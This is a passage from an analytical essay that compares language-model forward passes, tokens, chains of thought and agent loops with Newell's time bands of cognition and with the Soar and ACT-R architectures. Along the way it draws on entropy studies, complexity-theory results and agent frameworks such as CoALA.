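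The bottom row of the table shows a more serious difference. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists four situations in which Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal: a tie, a conflict, a rejection and a missing choice. ACT-R has no such mechanism, but it can at least wait. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) explains that when no rule matches, ACT-R does nothing until its buffers change, for example because a memory has arrived.

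When two tokens are equally likely, a language model's software in effect picks one at random, and the next pass starts on schedule. The model also runs every token through the same number of layers, however hard the choice, whereas Soar keeps retrieving knowledge until it has nothing left to add. A token cycle could therefore be a deliberate act but lack Soar's built-in way of moving from a single act to extended deliberation. Models sometimes write "wait" and reconsider, but they learn to do this in training, and the architecture doesn't require it.

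The pass view and the cycle view also give different counts when a pass doesn't produce exactly one token. In speculative decoding, where a large model checks a small model's guesses, one pass may yield four tokens. That would be one deliberate act on the pass view and four on the cycle view. The cycle view seems more sensible here, because it would be odd if a technique that only speeds up text generation removed three-quarters of a model's deliberate acts. However, the cycle view is hard to apply to diffusion language models, which revise many positions at once and so don't commit to tokens one at a time.

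### How many deliberate acts fit in a pass

Counting serial steps is another way to compare a pass with a deliberate act. Large language models often have 60 to 126 layers, which must run in order. The estimates below are simple arithmetic from Newell's figures, not a published result.

A deliberate act of 100 ms has time for about ten neural-circuit steps. If one layer does the work of one circuit step, then:

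60 layers ÷ 10 = 6 deliberate acts

126 layers ÷ 10 ≈ 13 deliberate acts

A deliberate act lasts about 100 neuron steps. If a layer corresponds to only one neuron step, a forward pass equals 0.6 to 1.3 deliberate acts, or about one.

Production systems give a third answer. Smolensky and colleagues match a layer with a production. A Soar production takes as long as a circuit step, so a pass would again equal 6 to 13 deliberate acts. But *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) notes that an ACT-R production takes 50 ms by default. Firing one is a whole deliberate act, so a pass would contain 60 to 126 of them.

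| What one layer matches | Layers per deliberate act | Deliberate acts per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron step | 100 | About 1 |
| Neural-circuit step or Soar production | 10 | 6 to 13 |
| ACT-R production | 1 | 60 to 126 |

The answer varies by a factor of 100 depending on the match. The first two rows would also double if we used the Common Model's 50 ms cycle, or if we counted attention and the rest of the layer, which run one after the other, as separate steps.

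Of the three comparisons, the one between a layer and a neural circuit is probably the best. Attention, like a neural circuit, uses a pattern in one place to fetch information from another, which is much more than a neuron does. An ACT-R production does more than a layer, because selecting it excludes every other rule, while a layer only adds its contribution to the total.

If we match a pass's serial steps to operations at Newell's neural circuit level, a pass has roughly as many steps as a person's brain can fit into one second. A person could make about ten elementary choices in that time, but a pass ends in the selection of only one token. A pass may therefore contain as much computation as several deliberate acts and still lead to only one choice. We can't determine by counting layers whether the amount of computation or the number of choices matters more.

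### Does a model predict or choose?

West and colleagues would reject the comparison on more basic grounds, because they argue that neural networks predict, while cognition requires decisions. They would group a language model, however well it writes, with the networks of Newell's biological band rather than the choices of his cognitive band.

West and colleagues illustrate this with a person using ChatGPT. The person writes a prompt, judges what the resulting text means, and then accepts it, edits it or asks for another attempt. They compare the person to the part of the mind that reasons and ChatGPT to the part that predicts. In the architecture they propose, networks supply information that may be useful, small sets of rules filter it, and a central production system makes the decisions.

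Sripada responds to this kind of argument by saying that prediction is central to human cognition too. In a 1980 experiment, Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard had people read sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". Electrodes on the scalp picked up a distinct response to "socks" within a few hundred milliseconds, which suggests that people were tracking which words were likely to come next. Sripada thinks prediction is such a powerful training signal that many features of human thought could emerge from it.

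This reply only partly succeeds. West and colleagues accept that brains predict, but deny that cognition is only prediction. Evidence that readers anticipate "butter" doesn't show that anticipating a word amounts to choosing one.

Their own description of ChatGPT provides a better reply. They observe that some of its operations, including directing attention, updating the text and repeating the cycle, "are not predictions", and they regard these as low-level rules for getting the right response out of the network. But updating the text and repeating the cycle turn a prediction into a commitment. Unlike a forecast of rain, which has no effect on the weather, a token that the software selects affects everything the model writes afterwards. This supports the cycle view but not the pass view.

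Training has also changed since West and colleagues wrote in 2023. Companies now train many models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever has led to good results. After such training, the probability of a token reflects both how likely existing text is to continue that way and how well that continuation has worked, so it is closer to a preference or a utility in a production system.

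### Most tokens are nearly forced

Even if selecting a token can be a choice, a model may have nothing to choose for most tokens. For example, once it has written "New Yor", adding the "k" is hardly a decision. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) measured how common such tokens are.

They gave Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. For each of more than a million tokens in its answers, they calculated the entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probabilities are spread:

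H = −Σ p log p

The sum is over every token in the vocabulary, and p is each token's probability. If one token is certain, the entropy is zero. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.69 when two tokens each have a 50% chance, and about 0.008 when one has a 99.9% chance and the other 0.1%.

About 51% of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model gave nearly all the probability to one option. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is close to the entropy of a coin toss. Low-entropy tokens were often the ends of words, pieces of code or parts of mathematical expressions. High-entropy tokens, which Wang and colleagues call "forking tokens", were often words that set the direction of the argument, such as "however", "because", "suppose" and "wait".

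They then tested whether the forks mattered. One test varied temperature, which controls how random the selection is, separately for tokens above and below the 0.672 threshold. Making the forks less random hurt the model's scores much more than doing the same to the other tokens. Making the forks more random worked far better than making the other tokens more random, which could reduce the output to nonsense.

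The main test was a training experiment. Normally, a model attempts mathematics problems many times, a program checks the answers, and training updates the model using every token in each attempt. Wang and colleagues used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The scores below are the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts at each question.

| Model before training | AIME 2024: all tokens | AIME 2024: top 20% | AIME 2025: all tokens | AIME 2025: top 20% |
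|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Ignoring 80% of the tokens during training made almost no difference to the smallest model's performance and improved the largest model's by 8 to 11 points. When Wang and colleagues trained on only that 80%, performance fell substantially. They suggest that models explore different lines of reasoning at the forks, which are the remaining 20%. The results come mainly from mathematics and one family of models. A test on a Llama model gave similar results, but the researchers found it less convincing because the model scored so poorly overall.

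This appears to count against the claim that every token is a deliberate act. A chain of 10,000 tokens would contain only about 2,000 real choices. Even that number is somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers chose the 20% cut-off, and many tokens near it partly continue a phrase and partly steer the argument.

However, Newell did not require a deliberate act to involve closely matched options. Recalling that one's dog is called Baxter counts as a deliberate act, even though no other name is a serious candidate. Likewise, a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has almost no uncertainty because it has learned the answer. High entropy can also mislead, since a model may give "thus" and "so" equal probability when the choice between them does not matter.

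The training results don't settle this either. Training can do little to raise the probability of a token that is already at 99.9%, so we expect such tokens to contribute little to learning. But a model may still use what it knows to predict tokens where it has little room to improve.

Still, some tokens look more like carrying out a choice than making one. Once a woman correcting "recieve" has settled on "ei", she needs time to type the letters but makes no further decision about spelling. Similarly, the second half of a long word may only complete a choice made in the first half. The most defensible form of the cycle view is therefore that each token gives the model an opportunity for a deliberate act, and that the model makes a choice at some tokens and finishes carrying one out at others. Soar is similar because it runs its full decision cycle even when only one operator is available.

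### What the model keeps between passes

Some critics say that a forward pass cannot be a step in thinking because the model retains nothing from it except the token it produced. On this account, each pass starts with an empty working memory and must reconstruct the previous pass's computation from the text alone.

This is wrong about how transformers run. Each token has its own residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how, at each layer, attention reads the states of all the preceding positions and uses them to update the current one. In practice, the software saves the keys and values that every layer computed for every earlier token, so the next pass can use them without recomputing them.

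Suppose a model is reading a detective story, and halfway through its layers at the word "butler" it has combined several clues that point to him. The keys and values from the later layers at that word can carry this result, so the model can retrieve it when naming the culprit 500 tokens later, even if the text never states it.

The critics are right that these records contain nothing the model couldn't derive from the text. The same model reading the same text would compute the same keys and values again, apart from small rounding differences, so the records just save work. By contrast, a person who pauses halfway through a sentence may have ideas that no one could reconstruct from the words so far.

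The records also differ from the working memories of Soar and ACT-R. ACT-R's buffers are small, and new contents overwrite the old. Laird notes that ACT-R models therefore must store many intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them later. A transformer's saved keys and values are more like that long-term memory than the buffers, because the model finds them by matching and normally keeps them as long as the text is in use. The model can add to them but cannot correct earlier entries.

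The order of the layers imposes a further restriction. Layer 40 can use what earlier tokens' streams contained when they reached layer 40, but not what layers 40 and above then added to them. A conclusion that first appears in layer 90 is available to later passes only above layer 90, where few layers remain to build on it. The early layers of a later pass can use that conclusion only if the model writes it down as a token.

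## The view that the chain of thought is where a model deliberates

On a common view, a model begins to deliberate in the everyday sense when it writes a chain of thought. A single forward pass resembles a quick, automatic response. With a chain of thought, the model can feed its written conclusions back into its first layer thousands of times, using each output as the starting point for the next.

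The comparison comes from a popular distinction in psychology, described in Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and effortful. *A Proposal for a Language Model Based Cognitive Architecture* (Knowles, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model's output to a thought that pops into a person's mind, which would make the model a kind of System 1.

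Liu and Wang (2026), in *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now*, argue for treating the chain of thought as the slow part. They compare it to inner speech, the silent talking that helps people keep a goal in mind and notice mistakes. They also connect it to Newell and Simon's theory of problem solving, in which a problem consists of an initial state, a goal state and operators that turn one state into another. Solving it means searching for a series of operators that leads to the goal. In a chain of thought, the text so far would be the current state, and each new step would apply an operator.

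Newell's table includes this kind of composition. Most adults can recall that 7 × 8 is 56, perhaps in a single deliberate act, but few can recall the product of 47 and 86. Most have to calculate 47 × 80 = 3,760, then 47 × 6 = 282, and add the two to get 4,042. Each step is an operation built from several deliberate acts, and the whole multiplication is a unit task built from operations. On the chain view, a pass or a token corresponds to a deliberate act, and the chain corresponds to the levels above it.

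The length of a chain of thought would not be enough to show that the model is deliberating. Someone who answers 100 unrelated questions from memory may perform as many deliberate acts as someone who works through a hard problem, but none of the answers builds on the others.

### Why one pass can run out of steps

Because the layers run in order, information goes through at most one step per layer in a pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) points out that a longer input makes this computation wider but no deeper.

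For many problems this doesn't matter, because the model can work on all parts of the input at once. It matters when each step depends on the result of the step before. Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order ABCDE, and someone follows a list of instructions for rearranging them:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two books | BACDE |
| Move the last book to the front | EBACD |
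| Reverse the whole row | DCABE |
| Swap the second and fourth books | DBACE |

Each new order depends only on the previous order and one instruction. A model that writes down every order can follow 1,000 instructions in 1,000 short steps, and the last step is no harder than the first.

A model that has to answer immediately needs another method. It could combine neighbouring instructions into one, since "swap the first two, then move the last to the front" is itself a single rearrangement. If it combines all the pairs at once, 1,000 instructions become 500, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. A million instructions would take 20 rounds. A model with 60 layers could in principle handle very long lists this way, if it had learned the method and each round took only a few layers. But some lists would still be too long, and adding layers would raise the limit without removing it.

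With four books or fewer, there are shortcuts that need only a fixed number of rounds however long the list is. Nobody knows of such a shortcut for five books, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, because they conjecture that some problems in the class NC¹ lie outside the class TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve the problems in TC⁰. For NC¹, the number of layers may grow slowly with the length of the input, as the number of rounds does in the pairing method. If any problem in NC¹ lies outside TC⁰, the five-book problem does.

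### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) contains the best-known results on how chain length affects a transformer's power. In the table below, n is the length of the input, and the second column gives the number of tokens for an input of length 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

| Tokens before the answer | If n = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
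|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | Slightly more at most; no known problem where it helps |
| About n | 1,000 | Any process that moves between a fixed number of states, such as the orders of five books |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

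The positive results rely on a transformer imitating a Turing machine. The machine changes its state and tape one step at a time, and the transformer can record each step as one token, so a chain of t tokens is enough to imitate t steps. A chain cannot do unlimited work with a few tokens, because a Turing machine can reproduce everything the transformer does with t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps.

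*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion using circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each token the transformer writes is the output of one gate. To compute the next gate, the transformer looks up that gate's inputs among the earlier tokens. A chain of T tokens can therefore imitate any circuit with T gates, however many layers it has. Li and colleagues describe writing a token as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero, because the next pass receives that result as a fresh input.

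Both results depend on simplified models of a transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the network's numbers grow slowly with the length of the text. For their positive results, they also assume an idealised form of attention that is split equally among some tokens and ignores the rest, and they slightly change how the network rescales its numbers between layers. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, with the circuit's wiring built in. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist but don't establish whether training would find them.

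The limits on a single pass also depend on precision. If precision grows with the length of the text, the claim that one pass cannot solve the five-book problem rests on the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹, which probably remains unproved. Anthropic published a proof of a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026, but Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes. If precision is fixed, as it is in real models, the claim needs no conjecture. Li and colleagues showed that a fixed-precision transformer without a chain of thought cannot even tell whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

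Longer chains continue to add power. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable chain length r(n) of at least n, and any ε greater than zero:

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

CoT(r(n)) stands for the yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with a chain of about r(n) tokens. The symbol ⊊ means that transformers can solve every problem with the longer chain that they can solve with the shorter one, and at least one more. For example, they can solve some problems with chains of about n^1.01 tokens that they cannot solve with chains of about n tokens.

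The proof starts from a 1965 theorem that computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. Translating between chains and Turing machines is inefficient, so this argument alone shows only that a model can solve more problems with t⁹ tokens than with t. Le and colleagues close this gap by padding the input with blank symbols, which makes the same chain shorter relative to its input. Their result doesn't depend on the conjecture about TC⁰, but it doesn't identify which everyday questions need a longer chain.

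### Accuracy with and without the steps

Li and colleagues tested their theory by training small transformers on several tasks, including one like the five-book problem. Models that learned to write every intermediate order did well. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five.

The chain also gave the models more to learn from, which could explain why they did better. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other models to produce the intermediate orders as extra outputs but didn't let them read these back. These models received the same information about the task without gaining any serial steps, and they still could not solve it well. Shallow models trained in this way did succeed, with inputs of reasonable length, at adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by seven, a task that is easy to do in parallel.

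He and colleagues examined how much trained models depend on their chains. They used lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements, drawn from a set of 60 rearrangements of five objects. Small transformers that wrote the running result after each item solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased the chain just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, about 1.7%. Models without a chain could solve short lists, and those with more layers could solve longer ones.

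These experiments also varied the length of the chain. Models trained to write a fixed number of steps solved the task only when the chain had one step for each item in the list. A model with half that many steps failed, so accuracy doesn't always rise steadily with more tokens.

The results for ordinary mathematics are harder to interpret. He et al. erased the chains of thought of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on the AIME competition and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. When they kept only the first part of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. A graph of accuracy against the amount of text kept would therefore partly show when models tend to write down their answers.

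Erasing a chain also removes formulas and partial results that a single pass might have been able to compute. Nobody knows the best accuracy that one pass could reach on these problems, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the problems require thousands of serial steps. It does show that these models needed what they had written, but not that the text accurately reports how they reached the answer.

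Adding tokens without content helps less. Li and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots before its answer and did no better than when it answered directly. A dot cannot pass on an intermediate result. Other researchers have found some benefit from filler tokens, which is possible because the extra positions let the model do more computation in parallel, although they don't add sequential steps.

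### Preparation and deliberation

In *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell described a trade-off between preparation, which is storing knowledge in advance so that it is available immediately, and deliberation, which is searching for an answer when the need arises. Different mixtures of the two can perform equally well. A chess master recognises tens of thousands of patterns and considers relatively few positions before each move, while the strongest chess computers of the 1980s had much less stored knowledge and examined millions.

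Newell used Soar to model behaviour at both ends of this range. He modelled immediate responses, such as those in Sternberg's memory experiment, and the way people solve puzzles such as cryptarithmetic, where they work out which digit each letter in a sum stands for.

The books on the shelf show what the trade-off can cost. There are 120 possible orders for five books, and 120 possible rearrangements. Suppose a system stores the result of applying each rearrangement to each order. It then has 14,400 stored answers and can follow 12 instructions in 12 lookups. It could save time by storing the results of longer sequences of instructions:

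| Instructions per lookup | Stored answers | Lookups for 12 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,400 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.7 million | 6 |
| 3 | 207 million | 4 |
| 12 | About 10²⁷ | 1 |

Going from 12 lookups to six takes a practical amount of storage, but doing everything in one lookup would take far more than any computer has. The calculation assumes a plain table, and a system that used the structure of the problem could do better. Still, the resources needed for preparation often grow rapidly when the number of possible situations multiplies with every step.

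In a language model, training is the preparation, and writing a chain of thought is deliberation in Newell's sense. The developer pays for training once but pays for a chain of thought every time someone asks a question. If a million people a day ask the same kind of question, training that shortens each answer by 1,000 tokens saves a billion tokens a day. For a rare question, it makes more sense to let the model work out the answer.

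Soar converts deliberation into preparation as it runs, by chunking the results into new rules. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. If it writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem on Monday, it may need just as many to solve the same problem on Tuesday, unless the developer has trained it on the solution or the harness has saved the solution. Reinforcement learning is closer to chunking, since successful chains of thought change the weights, but it happens during training.

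Training and reasoning can replace each other only up to a point. He and colleagues proved that for the most serial tasks, training can change only what a model writes in its chain of thought; it cannot produce a model that stays accurate on long inputs without one. Reasoning also cannot supply an arbitrary fact the model was never given, such as the name of a stranger's dog.

### Does the view need two systems?

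Psychologists disagree about whether people have two distinct systems of thought. Knowles and colleagues acknowledge these doubts but consider the theory a useful basis for comparison. They cite critics including Brendan Conway-Smith and Robert West, who argued in 2023 that the features said to distinguish the two systems form a spectrum. For instance, a skilled typist can type quickly and with little effort while pursuing a carefully chosen goal.

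If the two-system theory is wrong, calling a forward pass System 1 and a chain of thought System 2 explains very little. Speech doesn't distinguish the two systems either. Liu and Wang observe that both could produce language, for example when someone swears out of habit or explains a plan. A model that writes a fluent paragraph before its answer might be doing something more like swearing out of habit.

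However, the argument about serial steps would hold for transformers even if psychologists abandoned the two-systems theory. Newell's account also uses only one mechanism, the deliberate act, which a person can use once or thousands of times. Those who think a model deliberates in its chain of thought would do better to rely on Newell here than on Kahneman.

### Working step by step is not always weighing options

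Knowles and colleagues themselves denied that prompting a model to write a chain of thought gave it slow thinking. They wanted a system that could consider different strategies, concentrate on one part of a problem and revise what it had written. A language model cannot delete a token once the software has selected it, so they proposed placing several models inside a larger architecture with its own working memory.

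A model can work around its inability to delete text. A Turing machine constantly overwrites its tape, but Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer can imitate one by adding new tokens and looking up the relevant earlier ones. A model can likewise write that its second step was wrong and continue from the first. Models have also changed since 2023. Liu and Wang describe DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, as adjusting and restructuring its approach partway through a problem.

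The other part of the objection is stronger, because serial steps make extended deliberation possible but do not guarantee it. Following a list of instructions for moving books takes many serial steps but no weighing of options, and a model that writes out the order of the books after each move is only carrying out a procedure. Better evidence of deliberation is a chain that contains alternatives, reasons for preferring one of them, and later steps that depend on the choice. Some chains have all three, while others are more like the routine steps of long multiplication.

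### Steps without words

Engineers can also add serial steps without adding text. A looped transformer sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports earlier results showing that looped models can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of steps. When the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, looped models can do more than chains of thought.

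The example of the books shows why this might be so. Each loop updates every position at once, so a looped model could combine neighbouring pairs of instructions in each round and finish 1,000 instructions in about ten rounds. A chain adds one token at a time, and writing down each order would take far more than ten tokens.

If such a model weighed several options over many loops, it would be odd to deny that it deliberated just because it wrote nothing. The chain view can accommodate this by dropping the requirement that the steps be words and requiring only that results feed back into further computation. In most language models, the written chain is the main way for a result from a late layer to return to the first layer.

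### A chain is not one level

Chains of thought range from a few tokens to hundreds of thousands. Kimi K2.6 generates 43 tokens a second at the median provider. At that speed, a 20-token chain takes about half a second, and a 300,000-token chain would take almost two hours. By clock time, the short chain belongs with Newell's operations and the long chain with tasks that take hours. The long chain lasts 15,000 times as long as the short one, whereas neighbouring levels in Newell's table differ by a factor of ten.

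"Chain of thought" names a format, and text in that format can vary greatly in length. A 20-token chain might contain a single operation, while a very long one could contain operations, unit tasks and whole tasks. Newell's levels would therefore have to be found inside the chain. In a long mathematical chain, to use illustrative figures, a single calculation might take 20 tokens, an attempt to prove a lemma 2,000, and a whole approach to the problem 50,000. These parts would be related as Newell's levels are, because each larger part consists of smaller ones and has its own goal.

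## The view that deliberation belongs to the agent's whole loop

A chain of thought, however long, ends when the model gives its answer, and a new conversation starts without it. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) call language models "stateless" because nothing carries over from one call to the next unless other software saves it and puts it into the next prompt.

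On the loop view, deliberation belongs to the whole running system, because a model by itself only supplies responses. Goals, memories, the choice of actions and learning from results exist only while the model runs inside a harness that connects it to an environment, such as a folder of files or a website.

Sumers and colleagues gave the first full account of such loops. They treat the model as one component of an agent, and they use the word "deliberate" for agents that propose several actions, evaluate them and select one. But they don't argue that a model alone cannot deliberate.

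### A whole call as a single rule

Like the token view, their account starts from production systems. A production was originally a rule for rewriting text, for example "wherever XYZ appears, replace it with XWZ". A language model also turns one text into another. If X is the prompt and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are possible continuations, the model offers many productions at once and gives each a probability:

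X → X Yᵢ with probability P(Yᵢ | X)

X could be a question and each Yᵢ a different answer, together with any chain of thought that leads to it. One model call, which may involve thousands of forward passes, then counts as firing a single production.

Other comparisons matched a production with one layer of the network, or Soar's decision cycle with the selection of one token. The analogy fits at such different scales that we can't use it to determine which scale matters, so the argument for the loop view has to depend on what the other parts of the agent contribute.

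Much of what the loop contributes is memory. In Sumers and colleagues' CoALA framework, working memory holds the agent's goals, recent observations and intermediate results between calls to the model. Episodic memory records what happened in earlier cycles, and semantic memory holds facts. Procedural memory holds skills, some in the model's weights and some in the agent's program code.

### Repairing a program

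Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a billing program that crashes whenever a customer buys something on 31 January. The program sets the payment date by adding one to the month, and there is no 31 February. The steps in this example follow CoALA's decision cycle.

| Step | What happens in the first cycle | Which part does it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The crash report enters working memory | Harness |
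| Retrieve | A search of the project's notes finds a rule that payment is due in the next calendar month | Harness, using search terms from the model |
| Propose | The agent considers using the last day of February or adding 30 days | Model |
| Evaluate | Adding 30 days gives 2 March, which breaks the rule, so the agent selects the last day of February | Model |
| Act | The agent edits the code and runs the project's tests | Harness and environment |

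The next cycle starts with the test results, which show that the crash has gone but one test still fails. A customer who subscribes on 31 January should pay on 28 February and then on 31 March. The program gives 28 March instead, because it calculates each date from the previous one. The agent could write a special rule for subscriptions or calculate every date from the original start date. It chooses the second option, and all the tests pass.

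In the last cycle, the agent stores a note about the start date to help anyone who works on the program later. CoALA treats writing to long-term memory as an action, so the agent has to select this step just as it selected the edits.

Voyager, a real agent that plays the video game Minecraft, works much like this. It writes code for a new skill, runs the code and reasons about what happened. If the skill worked, Voyager adds it to a library. Otherwise, it revises the code and tries again. Later skills can use earlier ones, so the program for fighting a zombie can call the program for making a stone sword. According to Sumers and colleagues, tests against versions without the library confirmed that this memory matters. The library does a job similar to Soar's chunking, though the model's weights never change.

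Many agents run only part of the cycle. SayCan, a system for kitchen robots, scores 551 ready-made skills and performs the highest-scoring one. ReAct reasons once and then acts, without comparing alternatives. Tree of Thoughts proposes, evaluates and selects ideas, and can return to an earlier one, but its only external action is to submit an answer.

A system can therefore run a loop without weighing its options. In 1972, Newell and Simon gave a thermostat as one example of a production system. It reads the temperature, selects a rule and acts, but it doesn't deliberate in the everyday sense.

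### A much slower cycle than Soar's

CoALA's decision cycle has its steps in the same order as Soar's but usually takes far longer. The agent that ran a phone-app business for 24 hours made a tool call every 77 seconds on average, 770 times the length of Newell's deliberate act.

One cycle of the agent can also contain more reasoning than one decision cycle in Soar. A decision cycle in Soar corresponds to one deliberate act, and longer reasoning takes place in substates that extend over many cycles, as *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) notes. Like a deliberate act, the agent's cycle ends in one choice, but the agent can deliberate at length before making it. For example, the repair agent can write a paragraph comparing two ways to fix a date, which Soar would do in a substate.

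Newer agents include more of the mechanisms found in the older cognitive architectures. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, a review from July 2026, compares ten of these architectures with eight general agent platforms and 42 specialised systems. It finds that agents can already learn what to remember, recover from failures and ask for help when uncertain.

The review does not find certain combinations of these abilities. For example, Soar recognises a particular kind of impasse, works on it in a separate substate and then turns the solution into a new rule, but no system in the review does all three. The review also finds no agent that keeps to a plan until a specific condition makes it reconsider, and can then change its method. The list of gaps is provisional because a second person has not yet checked the reviewers' classifications.

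### A central system that makes the choices

In CoALA, a language model usually does both the proposing and the evaluating. West and colleagues, who think that networks predict and do not decide, would give the decisions to something else. In their proposed architecture, information passes through these stages:

1. Separate networks for vision, language, emotion and so on predict what will be useful and send it to a store called Middle Memory.
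2. Each item in the store has an activation level, which depends on how recently and often the system has used it and on how well it fits the current focus. Items with low activation fade.
3. Small sets of if-then rules, called shadow productions, pick out relevant items and put them in working memory. Each set has its own buffer there, so the sets don't interfere with one another.
4. A central production system compares its rules with working memory and fires one of them every 50 ms.
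5. The contents of both memories return to all the networks as their next input.

Suppose a man is following a path through a wood when his visual network supplies a large brown shape and his emotional network supplies alarm. A shadow production for vision can respond to the combination by putting "dangerous animal" in its buffer. The central system then drops the rule for following the path and selects one for backing away. When the central system needs information, it puts a request in a buffer instead of querying the networks directly, though ideally the networks will already have supplied the information.

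In this design the deliberate act takes place outside every network, and extended deliberation is a series of central productions. The timing would be awkward if one of the networks were a large language model. At the median provider, Kimi K2.6 writes only about two tokens per 50 ms cycle, so even a short sentence would arrive several cycles late and the central system would have to continue without it.

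West and colleagues proposed this architecture without testing it. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a similar design for a robot, in which a Soar agent is in charge and queries a language model for common-sense knowledge. Before acting on an answer, the agent can check it against its stored knowledge of the situation or consult a person. The researchers had used language models as a source of knowledge in other projects but had done little to connect one to this agent.

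A system of this kind would be the clearest case for the loop view, because the part that chooses would be separate from the language model. But in the repair example, the model evaluates the options and the harness carries out its choice. The architecture shows how deliberate acts could take place in the loop, but we can't conclude that they do in agents whose models choose the next action themselves.

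### Subtasks and the people who write them

By clock time, most agent episodes belong in Newell's rational band or above it. Their structure also fits. The repair is a task, fixing the crash and fixing the subscription dates are subtasks, and each subtask consists of smaller steps such as searching, editing and testing. A knowledge-level explanation also works well. We can explain why the agent chose the last day of February by its goal of stopping the crash and its knowledge of when payments were due, without mentioning tokens.

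However, programmers write some of this structure. Sumers and colleagues point out that a designer has to supply an agent's first procedures before it can do anything. According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), any language agent consists of distinct processes that run in a carefully planned order. The paper recommends taking that order from psychological models or existing AI algorithms. If a designer does this, human-like stages in the agent's episodes are not evidence that those stages arose naturally.

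Designers also have many structures to choose from. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies 28 of them by what the agent has to do and how its parts fit together. Applying the catalogue in four fields produced four different architectures.

The agent doesn't design its own loop, but that doesn't rule out the comparison with Newell's rational band, since people don't design their own brains either. A cycle that stays the same for every task can count as architecture in Newell's sense. The comparison is harder to defend when the loop's code contains knowledge about the task. For example, running the tests reflects the agent's knowledge if the model decides to do it because date calculations often go wrong, but it reflects a programmer's knowledge if the harness does it after every edit.

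Sumers and colleagues recommend using code sparingly, for general procedures such as searching through alternatives. An agent that follows this advice fits the rational band better than one that works through a detailed script.

They also suggest a way to separate an agent from its environment. Wikipedia is part of the environment because other people can change it, but a private copy that only the agent can edit could count as its memory. Similarly, running code on an outside machine is an external action, while running it in the agent's own virtual machine is a form of reasoning. If the repair agent tests its edits on a private copy of the program, the tests are part of its deliberation.

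### Teams of agents and the social band

Newell placed the social band at days and longer, and he doubted that groups could think as units because people exchange information so slowly.

Agents can exchange messages much faster. Kimi K2.6 would need about five seconds to write a 200-token message at the median provider's speed, and about 0.2 seconds on Cerebras. A discussion of ten such messages, one after another, would take less than a minute at the median speed and about two seconds on Cerebras. These times are calculated from the model's writing speed and leave out any reasoning before each reply.

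Such a team can have social organisation. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) includes patterns for orchestration, which manages a workflow, and negotiation, in which several parties reach an agreement. A team could therefore divide a job and settle a disagreement in ten seconds, the time Newell's table gives for one person's unit task.

Newell's reason for doubting groups is also weaker for agents. Most of what an agent keeps between calls is text, and it can send all of that text to another agent, whereas a person can't hand over the contents of their memory. Within a single call, the saved keys and values carry far more than a message could. But between calls, an agent can pass about as much to another agent as to its own next cycle.

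It can be unclear whether a system is one agent or two. If one prompt proposes actions and another evaluates them, Sumers and colleagues would call the pair a single agent when the prompts depend on each other, and would consider calling it a team when each is useful alone. The same messages at the same speed could then count as individual thought or as social interaction, so we can't tell from their duration which band they belong to.

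*System 0/1/2/3* (Taniguchi, Hirai and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to separate the fast and slow parts of social life by adding two systems to the familiar fast System 1 and slow System 2. System 0 is the "super fast" contribution of the body. For example, a well-designed pair of legs can walk down a slope without a motor or a computer. System 3 is the "super slow" level of groups, where languages, norms and institutions develop. The paper gives only relative time scales, with no figures in seconds.

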